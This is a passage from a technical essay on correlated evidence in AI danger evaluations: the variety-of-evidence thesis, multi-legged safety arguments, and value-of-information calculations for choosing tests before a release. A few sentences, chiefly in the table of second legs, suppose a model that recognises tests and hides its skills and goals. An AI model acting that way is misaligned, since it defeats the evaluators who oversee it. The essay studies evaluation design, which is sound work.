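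A biased danger evaluation would probably be much worse than that. Suppose a poor set-up clears every safe model and 60% of dangerous ones, a good set-up has the error rates of the reliable study, and evaluators think the two are equally likely. Two clear results have a ratio of 0.21 if they come from a shared set-up and 0.17 if they come from separate ones. Separate set-ups therefore give stronger evidence of safety, but their advantage is smaller than when an unreliable source gives the same result whatever it tests.

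This agrees with the full paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2023), which finds that the thesis holds in most realistic cases and still fails in some, though in a considerably smaller area than in the earlier models. The paper also criticises Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser because, in their model, a long run of agreement from one instrument makes it look more reliable and never makes the evidence look "too good to be true". In the cases where the thesis fails in Osimani and Landes's model, two matching reports fit better with a true hypothesis and a biased source.

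The evidence for using separate sources is strong but depends on the kind of fault. A shared source can do better than separate ones when its faults are random, rarely does when it is substantially biased, and never does when it is completely stuck.

### When tests share some faults but not all

Two evaluation teams usually share some things but not others. They may use different tools but the same grader, or test different aspects of danger that both depend on the model's general capability. Claveau and Grenier give a similar example from climate science, where warm years in the Canadian Prairies and in Eastern Europe are separate signs of climate change, but the El Niño cycle can cause both.

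They extended their model to cover degrees of sharing and found many more exceptions. In about 28% of the larger space, a small increase in the variety of aspects weakens the evidence. Making the sources slightly more independent can also weaken the evidence, even when each source is very likely to be reliable. They found these results by numerical search and did not prove them.

Landes disputes the way they measure degrees of independence between sources. The measure, which Claveau introduced in 2013, can produce negative probabilities. For example, if a source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable and unreliable sources are 90% likely to be stuck on the favourable answer, one combination of states gets a probability of about −0.03%.

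The measure for aspects has a related problem, because Claveau and Grenier drop the requirement that each aspect's own probability, p, stay fixed as the degree of sharing changes. If p starts at 0.8, moving halfway along their scale raises it to 0.813, so the move changes more than the degree of sharing. This casts some doubt on the 28% figure for small changes, but it doesn't affect structures A to D, where p is the same at both ends of the scale.

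Landes proposes a simpler measure for sources, in effect a weighted mixture of full sharing and full independence. Under this measure, evidence from stuck sources always gets stronger as the sources become more independent. In the second setting, the ratio for two tests of one aspect falls from 0.44 with a fully shared source to 0.36 at the halfway point and 0.25 with separate sources. Landes doesn't think this vindicates the thesis, because the exceptions between the extremes remain in other models. *Variety of Evidence* (Landes, 2018) had earlier defined variety using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and that version of the thesis also held in many models but not all.

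Landes's measure seems safer for suite designers. By that measure, replacing some of the shared parts, such as the grader or the tools, is worthwhile even if the teams can't work completely separately.

### What a suite designer should change first

Evaluators who doubt their set-up should change the source before they change the aspect. In the second setting, giving the test of a second aspect its own source improves the ratio from 0.48 to 0.19. Testing a second aspect on the old set-up makes the evidence weaker than a single clear result. A developer that adds ten new topics to one automated test system may therefore gain much less than the list would lead readers to expect.

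The thesis compares evidence after both results have come back clear, but a designer has to choose a test before knowing its result. The reversal between A and C is therefore not a reason to run the same test again. In structure A the second result is certain to match the first, so running the second test can't improve any decision. In structure C the second result could be clear or a flag, and either would change the estimate. The reversal does affect how evaluators should read a row of clear results, and it gives them a reason to check the source.

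Bovens and Hartmann discuss such a check, which they call calibration. An archaeologist who doubts a dating technique can try it on objects with reliable dates carved into them. Evaluators can similarly run the same set-up on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If the set-up flags that model, then it doesn't clear every model it tests.

In Claveau and Grenier's model, this one check is very valuable. With b reduced to zero, the ratio for two clear results in structure C is q²/p², which is 0.04 in the second setting. Without the check, even two separate sources testing two aspects only lower the ratio to 0.19. Once evaluators trust the source, testing a new aspect is also much better than retesting the old one, which would leave the ratio at q/p, or 0.20.

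A real check would be worth less than this, because the known model, like a deliberately misaligned test model, may not hide its ability in the way evaluators fear. Evaluators should run the known model with the same tools, time limit and grader as the model under test. If they suspect a fault that the known model wouldn't trigger, they still need a second source that doesn't share that fault.

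## Adding proof to testing in software safety arguments

Software safety engineers often support a claim with a second argument of a different kind. They call each argument a leg. One leg might use thousands of test runs without a failure, and another might use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires.

### Why engineers add a second leg

Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004) uses the example of a protection system, such as one that shuts down a reactor, to explain why a safety argument might need a second leg. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. If the system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, provided that the test demands resemble real ones. If they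 are only 99% sure of that resemblance, their doubt about the claim could be nearly 2%. More tests would reduce only the statistical half of this doubt.

A second line of argument, or leg, might reduce the remaining doubt if it makes different assumptions. Some engineers pair proof with testing, while others pair a record of good development practice with an examination of the finished software. Sometimes two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other. The UK's defence standard 00-55 suggested proof and statistical testing as legs, and the safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs for its protection software.

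In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation still expects both evidence of excellent production and checks of the finished system by people independent of its suppliers. If those checks find many faults, inspectors also question the production evidence. Even with both kinds of evidence, the regulator thinks engineers can't currently justify claiming fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system.

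Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs of an argument independent if the doubts about each can be multiplied, so that two legs giving 90% confidence each would give 99% together. They doubted that real legs are independent. For example, engineers who find that their tests don't represent real use have reason to wonder whether they have also misunderstood other things, such as the specification behind their proof.

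### A network with a shared source of doubt

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how this kind of dependence affects a two-legged argument. The argument is again meant to support the claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. The testing leg needs an oracle, which decides whether the system responded correctly to each test, and the proof leg needs a specification. Engineers may derive the oracle from the same specification, so an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

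The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it.

| Variable | Meaning | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Whether the specification is correct | Nothing |
| S | The system's true probability of failing on a demand | Z |
| O | Whether the oracle is correct | Z |
| T | Whether testing finds any failures | S and O |
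| V | Whether the proof succeeds | S and Z |
| C | Whether assessors accept the claim | T and V |

Littlewood and Wright study the case in which the tests find no failures and the proof succeeds. With a correct oracle, a system passes n tests with probability (1 − S)ⁿ. With a correct specification, the proof nearly always succeeds for a perfect system and rarely for an imperfect one. As pessimistic simplifications, Littlewood and Wright assume that the system passes every test if the oracle is wrong, and that the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong.

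### How much the second leg helps

In the most favourable example, the specification has a 65% chance of being correct and the oracle a 50% chance. The system has a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct and 40% if it isn't. Imperfect systems fail on one demand in a thousand on average. The proof wrongly rejects 1% of perfect systems and wrongly accepts 4% of imperfect ones, given a correct specification. The testing leg has 4,602 tests.

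The probability that the claim is false is about 12% with either testing or proof alone, and 4.5% with both, a little over a third of that.

Multiplying the two 12% doubts would give 1.4%, which is far too low because both figures already include the initial 80% confidence, and multiplying them counts it twice. Likelihood ratios avoid this. The ratio is 0.58 for clean tests alone and 0.56 for a successful proof alone. If the two were conditionally independent, together they would reduce the doubt from its initial 20% to 7.3%.

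The actual figure is better than that, because the example assumes that the two errors tend not to occur together. Littlewood and Wright state that the covariance between the correctness of the specification and of the oracle is +0.075, but their printed probabilities give −0.075, and only those probabilities reproduce their results. The table shows how much this matters when everything else stays the same.

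| Covariance | Chance the oracle is wrong if the specification is right | Chance the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong | Doubt after both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.075 (as printed) | 62% | 29% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 6.9% |
| +0.075 | 38% | 71% | 9.1% |

The bottom row matches the situation the paper set out to study, and there the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. The headline result shows what two legs can achieve when their weaknesses are complementary, so it is a poor guide to legs that share a specification.

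Another of their examples has a positive covariance. A wrong specification raises the chance of a wrong oracle from 12.5% to 50%. The proof alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%. Engineers who had already finished testing would gain little from a proof that might take them years.

### How a successful proof can lower confidence

If the link between the errors is strong enough, a successful proof weakens the safety argument. In the last example, suppose the oracle is wrong exactly when the specification is wrong, which happens 20% of the time. The proof still wrongly rejects 10% of perfect systems and wrongly accepts 10% of imperfect ones. Of 10,000 systems, 8,000 have a correct specification and oracle.

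| Systems remaining | Correct specification and oracle | Both wrong | Systems that break the claim | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After clean tests | 4,713 | 2,000 | 592 | 8.8% |
| After clean tests and a successful proof | 3,671 | 2,000 | 589 | 10.4% |

Testing has already removed nearly all the bad systems that have a correct oracle. Of the 592 bad systems left, 589 have a wrong specification, so the proof succeeds for all of them. It fails for 1,042 other systems, but only two or three of those are bad. The proof therefore removes mostly good systems, which raises the share of bad ones among those that remain.

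The chance that the specification is wrong rises from 30% after the tests to 35% after the proof. The specification corresponds to a stuck source in Claveau and Grenier's model, where a second clear result can make it more likely that a source is stuck.

Littlewood and Wright also found a much more extreme case by numerical search. The tests and the proof each raise confidence in the safety claim when used alone, but adding the proof after the tests greatly lowers it.

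| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The specification in this case has only a 0.034% chance of being wrong. But even when the specification is correct, only about 1% of systems are perfect, and the proof almost never succeeds for an imperfect one. A successful proof is therefore more than a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is correct.

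The proof is still worth having without any tests. Most of the initial 20% doubt concerns faulty systems built to a correct specification, and the proof rules out nearly all of these. After 10,006 clean tests, the tests have already removed that doubt. The proof then removes little more doubt but raises the chance of a wrong specification to 3.7%. In this example, wrong specifications usually come with bad systems and wrong oracles, so the proof also makes the clean tests less convincing.

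Littlewood and Wright begin their explanation with the tests, which cast some suspicion on the oracle and, through it, on the specification. In their figures, testing accounts for only a small part of the result, raising the chance of a wrong specification from 0.034% to 0.042%, and the proof accounts for the rest.

The order of the legs matters. Littlewood and Wright searched for a case in which helpful tests lowered confidence after a helpful proof and found none. For the claim that the system never fails, they can prove that no such case exists in their model. But tests can still add almost nothing after a proof. In one example, 19,921 tests without a failure raise confidence from 59% to 71% on their own, but only from 67.018% to 67.025% after a successful proof.

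### What the model says about real assessments

Littlewood and Wright say that their results concern "what might happen, rather than what will happen", and they don't claim that real assessors should expect a successful proof to lower their confidence. They say that some of the values in the dramatic case look unrealistic, including the near-certainty about the specification. They also leave out much, such as staff competence and the possibility that the tests don't resemble real use.

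The assumption that a proof always succeeds when the specification is wrong is also questionable. Programmers make mistakes whatever they are building, so a proof should sometimes fail against a wrong specification too. In the example with 10,000 systems, a successful proof lowers confidence only if proofs succeed for more than about 78% of the systems with a wrong specification. If they succeeded for half of those systems, the doubt would fall from 8.8% to 6.3%.

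The reversal is therefore probably uncommon. The more practical lesson is that a second leg may add far less than its strength alone suggests. Littlewood and Wright's model had only six variables, yet it produced results they hadn't foreseen when they built it. They could see why only because they had worked out the formula for the doubt, and they warn against trusting a network's numerical output without that kind of understanding.

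### Confidence in AI safety cases

AI developers adopted safety cases much later than nuclear engineers did. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers have since built templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) expanded part of such a template and tried to measure how confident anyone could be in it. They chose the claim that the developer would take the system offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack appearing. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within the next five, and shut the system down within one more. They used made-up confidence levels of 48%, 81% and 56% for these steps, and 80%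 for the assumption that each step follows the last without delay. Multiplying the four gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim.

Each of the three steps needs evidence and a condition that makes the evidence relevant, so with the assumption about delays, the argument has seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett, Fox and colleagues thought this would be very hard, and a full safety case would have many more components. They suggested that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

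A second leg helps only if it supports a claim that the first leg already supports. The seven-day claim depends on detection, updating and shutdown all working, so good evidence about shutdown can't make up for poor detection. Suppose the developer finds a second, independent argument for detection that also gives 48% confidence. Multiplying the doubts raises confidence in detection to 73%, but confidence in the whole claim rises only from 17% to 26%.

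Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) build this distinction into their method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case also used the Assurance 2.0 framework. Where every step must succeed, they multiply the confidence in each step, given the steps before it. Where arguments support the same claim in different ways, they multiply the doubts. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and automated analysis of the code gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so confidence in the claim is 99.5%.

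Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by the assessors' confidence that the legs are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the final figure is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. They conclude that diversity adds little when assessors doubt that the legs are independent. But the calculation gives no credit for cases in which the legs overlap. In their own treatment of complete overlap, the stronger leg keeps its 95%. Using that figure for the remaining 10% of cases would give about 99%.

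Even the 95% isn't a guaranteed minimum, because it assumes that success on one leg gives no reason to doubt the other. Littlewood and Wright showed that it can raise such doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network for parts of an argument with complicated dependencies, and cite Littlewood and Wright's model as an example. Bloomfield and Rushby's simpler formula is best kept for legs whose sources of error assessors have already compared. It can't determine whether the legs are diverse, because it takes their diversity as an input.

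### What would count as a second leg for an AI model

Formal proof is unlikely to supplement testing for most danger hypotheses as it does in software safety arguments. A proof might cover software around the model, such as the code that limits which files the model can reach. To prove that a model can't help a novice make a virus, someone would first have to define "help" mathematically, and any mistake in the definition would carry over to the proof.

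Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that could serve as separate legs. An inability argument holds that the model can't cause the harm, a control argument that safeguards would prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument that the model wouldn't cause the harm even though it could. Most danger evaluations belong to the inability leg.

Evidence about how developers made the model is another candidate. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a task force of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers wants evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. The task force thinks its positions apply to AI used in nuclear plants. Danger evaluations all examine the product, so records of what a developer removed from the training data would add evidence about the process.

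The threat model, the developer's account of how an AI model could cause serious harm, is the closest thing the model has to a specification. Evaluators use it to choose their tasks and decide what counts as a dangerous answer. If it leaves out a route to harm, several legs of the safety argument could wrongly succeed because of that omission.

| Possible second leg | Weakness in ability tests that it could cover | What could still mislead both legs |
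|---|---|---|
| Control | The tests failed to draw out an ability | A route to harm missing from the threat model |
| Trustworthiness | The tests failed to draw out an ability | A model that recognises tests and hides both its skills and its goals |
| Training records | A broken tool or a poor grader | A wrong idea of which knowledge is dangerous |

Of these, a control argument looks like the best partner for ability tests, as long as the people testing the safeguards don't assume the model is as weak as the ability tests suggest. If they use the model itself as the attacker and fail to get its best work, both the ability tests and the control argument will look stronger than they are.

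A system can gain a safeguard without its safety argument gaining a leg. Lee and colleagues describe "barrier" arguments, in which human review catches what automated content filters miss. The system then has two defences, but if the evidence for both comes from one set of simulated attacks, its safety argument still has only one leg.

It may be better to check the shared source directly. In the example with 10,000 systems, suppose engineers review the specification after the clean tests instead of attempting a proof. If the review caught half of the wrong specifications and rejected none of the correct ones, the doubt would fall from 8.8% to 5.2%, whereas the successful proof raised it to 10.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby get a similar benefit in their own invented example, where requiring good evidence that the specification is testable, before testing starts, cuts the chance that an incorrect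 system passes from 33% to 13%.

In the equivalent review for an AI model, outside experts would list the ways the model could cause harm before seeing the developer's list. If they listed a serious threat that the developer had missed, evaluators would know that the threat model was incomplete and which test to write next. If the lists matched, every leg of the safety argument that uses the threat model would become somewhat more credible, though experts with the same training might all overlook the same danger.

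## A worked release decision: which test to run next

Evaluators can review the threat model to find which test to write next. More often, they already have several tests but can't run them all. The best choice depends on the decision the results will inform and on how the tests overlap.

The invented model that test A cleared has a 1 in 28 chance (3.6%) of being dangerous. Evaluators have time for one more test before the developer decides whether to release it. They can run B, the near-copy of A, or a new test, C. Used alone, C is weaker than B because it clears 50% of dangerous models, while B clears 30%. Both clear 90% of safe models. But C is conditionally independent of A, perhaps because another team built it around a different kind of task.

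### The threshold for release

Suppose that holding back a safe model causes a loss of 1 unit, releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 39, and correct decisions cause no loss. If the chance of danger is p, releasing the model has an expected loss of 39p, and holding it back has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/40, so the developer should release the model only if the chance of danger is below 2.5%. At 3.6%, the developer should hold it back.

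Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, used the same kind of threshold for medical expert systems, which recommend tests and treatments to doctors. They point out that a test is worthless if every possible result leaves the probability on the same side of the threshold.

| Result after a clear A | How often it happens | Chance of danger | Right decision |
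|---|---|---|---|
| B clear | 97% | 3.3% | Hold back |
| B flag | 3% | 11% | Hold back |
| C clear | 89% | 2.0% | Release |
| C flag | 11% | 16% | Hold back |

The developer should hold the model back whatever the result of test B, so running B can't improve the decision. If the result of test C is clear, the developer can release the model.

Kaur gives a formula that shows this without a table. A result permits release if its likelihood ratio is below 1/(L × O), where L is the harm of releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm of holding back a safe one, and O is the current odds of danger. Here the threshold is 27/39, or 0.69. After a clear result on A, the likelihood ratio of a clear result is 0.93 on B and 0.56 on C, so only a clear result on C would permit release.

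A team that treated B as independent of A would wrongly put the chance of danger at 1.2% after a clear B, and would release the model. In the earlier group of 10,000 models, A clears 8,400, and this team would release 8,127 of them, including 270 dangerous ones. Its average loss would be 1.28 per model, compared with 0.96 if it had skipped B and held every model back.

### The value of seeing a result first

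The value of information is the expected fall in loss from being able to see a result before deciding:

value = lowest expected loss without the test − average of the lowest expected losses after each possible result

The average weights each result by its probability. Without another test, the developer holds the model back and expects to lose 27/28, or 0.964. With C, it releases the model after a clear result and holds it back after a flag:

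- A clear result has a probability of 0.886. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of 39 × 0.0202, or 0.786, which contributes 0.696.
- A flag has a probability of 0.114. Holding the model back then has an expected loss of 0.844, which contributes 0.096.

Running C lowers the developer's expected loss from 0.964 to 0.793, so C is worth about 0.17. If the developer runs B instead, it holds the model back whatever the result, so its expected loss stays at 0.964 and B is worth 0.

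The team that thought B was independent would have valued it at 0.45 and run it instead of C. Its mistake about overlap would have led it to choose the wrong test as well as misread the result.

C is worth running if its benefit exceeds its cost, including the cost of any delay. If needlessly holding back a safe model costs $10 million, evaluators should pay up to about $1.7 million for C and nothing for B.

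### Good's theorem, and when free evidence can hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. It improves the decision on average if there is some chance that the result will change which action is best. Frank Ramsey had already reached the same conclusion in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson that also anticipated it.

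The proof starts from the fact that the expected loss from an action today is the average of its expected losses after each possible result. A developer who sees the result can always keep today's best action, which leaves that average unchanged, and will switch only if another action has a lower expected loss. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz puts this in terms of gains, where the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

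The theorem is about averages, so a particular result can still mislead. Of the 7,440 models in the crowd that both A and C clear, 150 are dangerous. It also needs several conditions:

- The test costs nothing.
- Running it doesn't change what the available actions would lead to.
- The decision-maker learns exactly one of a fixed set of results, which don't overlap, and what they learn is true.
- They update by Bayes' rule, using the correct conditional probabilities.
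- They choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

The team that released models on the strength of B broke the fourth condition, which is why a free test made its decisions worse.

In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, learning changes the outcome. Someone who wants to read a crime novel may sensibly refuse a free plot summary, because knowing the villain would spoil the book. A danger evaluation can also have side effects. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the model's actions affected real people, so the harm such a test might do counts against running it.

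The third condition matters when someone else chooses what to report. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If asked, its owner replies "rose or teal" when it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. A bet pays 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. This bet loses a third of a unit on average, so someone who doesn't ask should decline it. Someone who asks and takes the answer at face value will think teal has a 50% chance whichever answer they get, so they will always bet and take that average loss.

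Both answers are true, but they overlap because each includes teal. A person who knew how the owner chose the answers would take "teal or ochre" to mean ochre, and would gain a third of a unit on average by asking. Readers of a system card could make a similar mistake if they accepted a clear result without asking whether the developer would have published a flag.

### Why the most informative test may not be the most useful

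Evaluators who can't agree on costs might prefer to choose the test that reduces their uncertainty most. The standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty about danger, measured as entropy, is 1 bit when the probability of danger is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The mutual information between a test's result and danger is the expected fall in this uncertainty. After a clear result on test A, the uncertainty is 0.222 bits. Test B would lower it to 0.220 on average, providing 0.003 bits of information, and test C would lower it to 0.198, providing 0.025.

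This ranks B and C correctly, but it can go wrong. A third candidate, D, never flags a safe model, so a flag from D proves that a model is dangerous. D flags 25% of the dangerous models that A missed and clears the other 75%. It provides 0.045 bits, nearly twice as much as C, but it is worth nothing to this developer because neither result changes the decision to hold the model back. A flag confirms that decision, and a clear result leaves the chance of danger at 2.7%, still too high for release.

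If the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 19 instead of 39, the threshold rises to 5%. The developer would then release the model based on A alone, so flags matter because they can stop the release.

| Test | Mutual information | Value if a dangerous release costs 39 | Value if it costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.003 bits | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.025 bits | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.045 bits | 0 | 0.17 |

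Higher stakes don't always make another check more valuable. Pettigrew discusses someone who pulls a locked door a second time. The second pull will almost certainly give the same result, but it may be worthwhile if the stakes are very high and the effort very small. This is right for the door, because the person would lock it if they found it open. Similarly, when the loss from a dangerous release is 19, a flag from B would lead the developer to hold the model back. When the loss is 39, the developer is already holding it back, so a flag wouldn't change the decision.

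Test B can change the decision only if a dangerous release is between 8.1 and 29.1 times as bad as a needless delay. The range for C is 5.4 to 48.6, and C is worth more than B throughout that range. Evaluators could therefore choose C over B without agreeing on the ratio, provided the two tests cost about the same to run. Choosing between C and D needs more care because D would be the better test at some low ratios.

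### When one test at a time is not enough

Suppose the threshold is 1.5%, which corresponds to a dangerous release being about 66 times as bad as a needless delay. A clear result on C leaves the chance of danger at 2.0%, still above the threshold, so C has a value of 0. If evaluators look only one test ahead, they will stop testing.

But suppose they could also run a second test with the same error rates as C, conditionally independent of both A and C. If C and the second test both came back clear, the chance of danger would be 1.1%, low enough to release the model. Together the two tests are worth 0.19, even though each is worth 0 alone.

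| Threshold for release | Value of one C-type test | Value of two | What the second adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2.5% | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The second test adds more than the first at the two lower thresholds and less at 5%. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less once you have the others, and complements if each is worth more. The same two tests can be either, depending on the decision, even though their errors are unrelated at every threshold.

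Information may not have diminishing returns, as economists have known since a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz (recounted in Whitmeyer, 2024, *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*). *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives a small example. Someone can label an item as one of two equally likely kinds, gaining 1 if right and losing 3 if wrong, or decline and get 0. Two independent observations are each right three quarters of the time. Labelling based on one observation gains ¾ − 3 × ¼ = 0 on average. Labelling only when both agree gains 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16. Krause and Guestrin explain that we may need several observations before we change our action.

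Greedy selection, which adds one test at a time, is guaranteed to do reasonably well when returns diminish, but that guarantee doesn't cover the value of information. It can still work well. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a system for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce accuracy. The risk of choosing poorly is greatest when a developer is holding a model back and no single clear result would be enough to release it.

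Running the two tests in sequence also saves money. If the first test flags danger, a clear result on the second can't bring the chance of danger below 1.5%, so evaluators can stop. They would need the second test only 89% of the time. Testing in sequence is worthwhile if each test costs less than about 0.10, while paying for both in advance is worthwhile only if each costs less than 0.097.

### A procedure for choosing the next test

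These calculations suggest six steps.

1. Name the decision, the person who will make it and the options they have. In its worked case of a company called RobotCorp, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) replaces the question of whether to deploy with an earlier one: whether to keep investing in safety controls and evidence. It names the head of product development as the decision-maker and notes that a decision to halt the safety work can be reversed.

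2. List the explanations of the current results that would make the model dangerous, and ask which of them would also mislead each candidate test. Suppose six sevenths of A's misses come from a weak set-up that B shares, and B misses 30% of the remaining dangerous models. B would then miss 6/7 + 0.3 × 1/7 of the dangerous models that A missed, which gives the 90% assumed from the start.

3. Estimate the conditional likelihood ratios as ranges. If B misses anywhere from 75% to 95% of the dangerous models that A missed, and still clears 97% of the safe ones, it remains worthless at a threshold of 2.5%. If C misses 40% to 70%, and still clears 90% of safe models, its value could be anything from 0.31 to 0. The evaluators can rule out B, but they need to know more about C.

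4. Work out the value of each candidate and subtract its cost. Include the staff time, the delay and any harm the test could do.

5. Look ahead if no single test is worth its cost. Heckerman and colleagues rank the tests by net value, then calculate the net value of the best two together, the best three and so on. If any of these sets is worth its cost, they run the first test and repeat the whole calculation. Because near-copies tend to have similar values and end up next to each other in the ranking, evaluators should also try sets that mix different kinds of test.

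6. Stop when no available test or set of tests is worth its cost, and take the action that is best at the current probability. Stopping doesn't mean the model is safe. It may mean that holding it back is right and no affordable test could change that.

Adding options in the first step can change the value of every test. Suppose the developer can also release the model to a few trusted partners, with a loss of 0.3 if the model is safe and 10 if it is dangerous. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model publicly is 39, the restricted release is now the best action after test A comes back clear. C's value falls from 0.17 to 0.11 because the developer has a better alternative to holding the model back. B's value rises from 0 to 0.015 because the developer would cancel the restricted release if B flagged the model.

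An option is useful only if someone can carry it out in time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation is valuable only through repairs that depend on its findings. In the deployment it studied, findings arrived every two weeks, but the system in use changed only three times. This suggests that repairs were scarcer than information, although bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. A developer that has more findings than it can act on should spend its next dollar on engineers who can fix problems instead of on another test.

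The ranges in the third step show how far a choice depends on a guess, but making the final decision from a range is harder. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't hold for people who use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, under the plausible decision rules for such people, who might prefer not to see a free result. A practical compromise is to use the range to compare tests, then settle on one working figure before seeing the result. With the costs used here, the average of the range is the right figure if evaluators think each part of it is equally likely and won't learn more before deciding.

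Evaluators also need to repeat the calculation after each result. At the 2.5% threshold, B is worth nothing once A comes back clear. But if they then run C and it also comes back clear, the developer is ready to release the model, and a flag from B would stop the release by raising the chance of danger from 2.0% to 6.4%. If B and C err for unrelated reasons, B is now worth 0.05.

If C gives a flag instead, evaluators would need four more independent clear results from tests like C to bring the chance of danger back below 2.5%. Those four tests would be worth 0.17 together, and because evaluators would stop at the first flag, the tests would be worth running only if each cost less than about 0.05. Evaluators can reasonably keep testing after a bad result if they include every result in the estimate and allow for overlap between tests. Otherwise, they could keep running near-copies of the same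 test until the estimate looked low enough.

Nobody knows how much harm releasing a dangerous model would do, and for a catastrophe 39 may be far too low. If the true figure were a million, release would require a chance of danger below about one in a million. After a clear result from A, that would take 18 independent clear results like C's, and a safe model would get all 18 only 15% of the time. Any realistic chance that the tests share a fault would make that threshold unreachable. In that case, more tests of this kind can't justify release, and the developer should look for safeguards that would reduce the harm from releasing a dangerous model.

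### If the assumed dependence is wrong

C is the better choice because of an assumption about how the tests overlap, so it matters how wrong that assumption could be. Suppose that after A gives a clear result, the next test automatically repeats that result some share of the time and otherwise errs independently of A. The share can range from 0%, where the next test is independent of A, to 100%, where it always repeats A's clear result. The table gives the value of each test at both thresholds.

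| Share of clear results repeated automatically | B at 2.5% | C at 2.5% | B at 5% | C at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is more accurate than C on its own, so it would be at least as good in every row if the two tests overlapped with A equally. C is the better choice only because it overlaps less. Assuming C is independent of A, B would be better only if it repeated A's clear results less than about a third of the time (32% at the lower threshold and 36% at the higher). The rates assumed for B imply that it repeats them 70% of the time for safe models and 86% for dangerous ones, so the evaluators could overestimate B's overlap by a lot and still be right to prefer C.

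They have much less room for error about C itself. At the 2.5% threshold, C loses all its value if it repeats A's clear results more than 29% of the time. If its rate for safe models stays at 90%, a correlation of just 0.16 between its misses and A's makes it worthless. Two teams using different tasks could easily have misses that correlated, for example because both tested the same weak version of the model. At the 5% threshold, C loses value gradually and, with B as originally assumed, still beats B until C repeats about 84% of A's clear results.

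Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, finds a similar sensitivity in a larger example. A team trains 500 versions of a model, expects 10 to be good enough, and releases only the versions that pass all 12 tests. Each test passes 30% of bad versions and fails 5% of good ones. The team assumes that the scores underlying the tests have a correlation of 0.2 among good versions and also among bad ones, so it expects to release 0.4 bad versions. If the true correlation is 0.4, the team should expect to release 4.3 bad versions, and the share of released versions that are good falls from 94% to 62%.

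Adding tests is an inefficient way to compensate for correlated errors. In another example, with 100 bad versions for every good one, Pollanen calculates how many tests a version must pass for 99% of released versions to be good. It must pass 8 if the tests are independent, 74 at a correlation of 0.3 and 5,182 at 0.5. The suite of 5,182 tests also rejects more than nine in ten good versions. These figures assume that a single factor makes all the tests err together, but real suites may have several partly shared faults.

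Evaluators can't get the correlation they need from an ordinary table of test scores. Pollanen explains that scores across a mixed group of models may rise and fall together because some models are better than others, even if the tests' errors are unrelated. Measuring the shared errors requires knowing which models are bad. In Pollanen's second example, a team might need about 221,000 known bad versions, none of which passed, to certify a rule without assuming any particular form of dependence, and nobody will have that many dangerous models.

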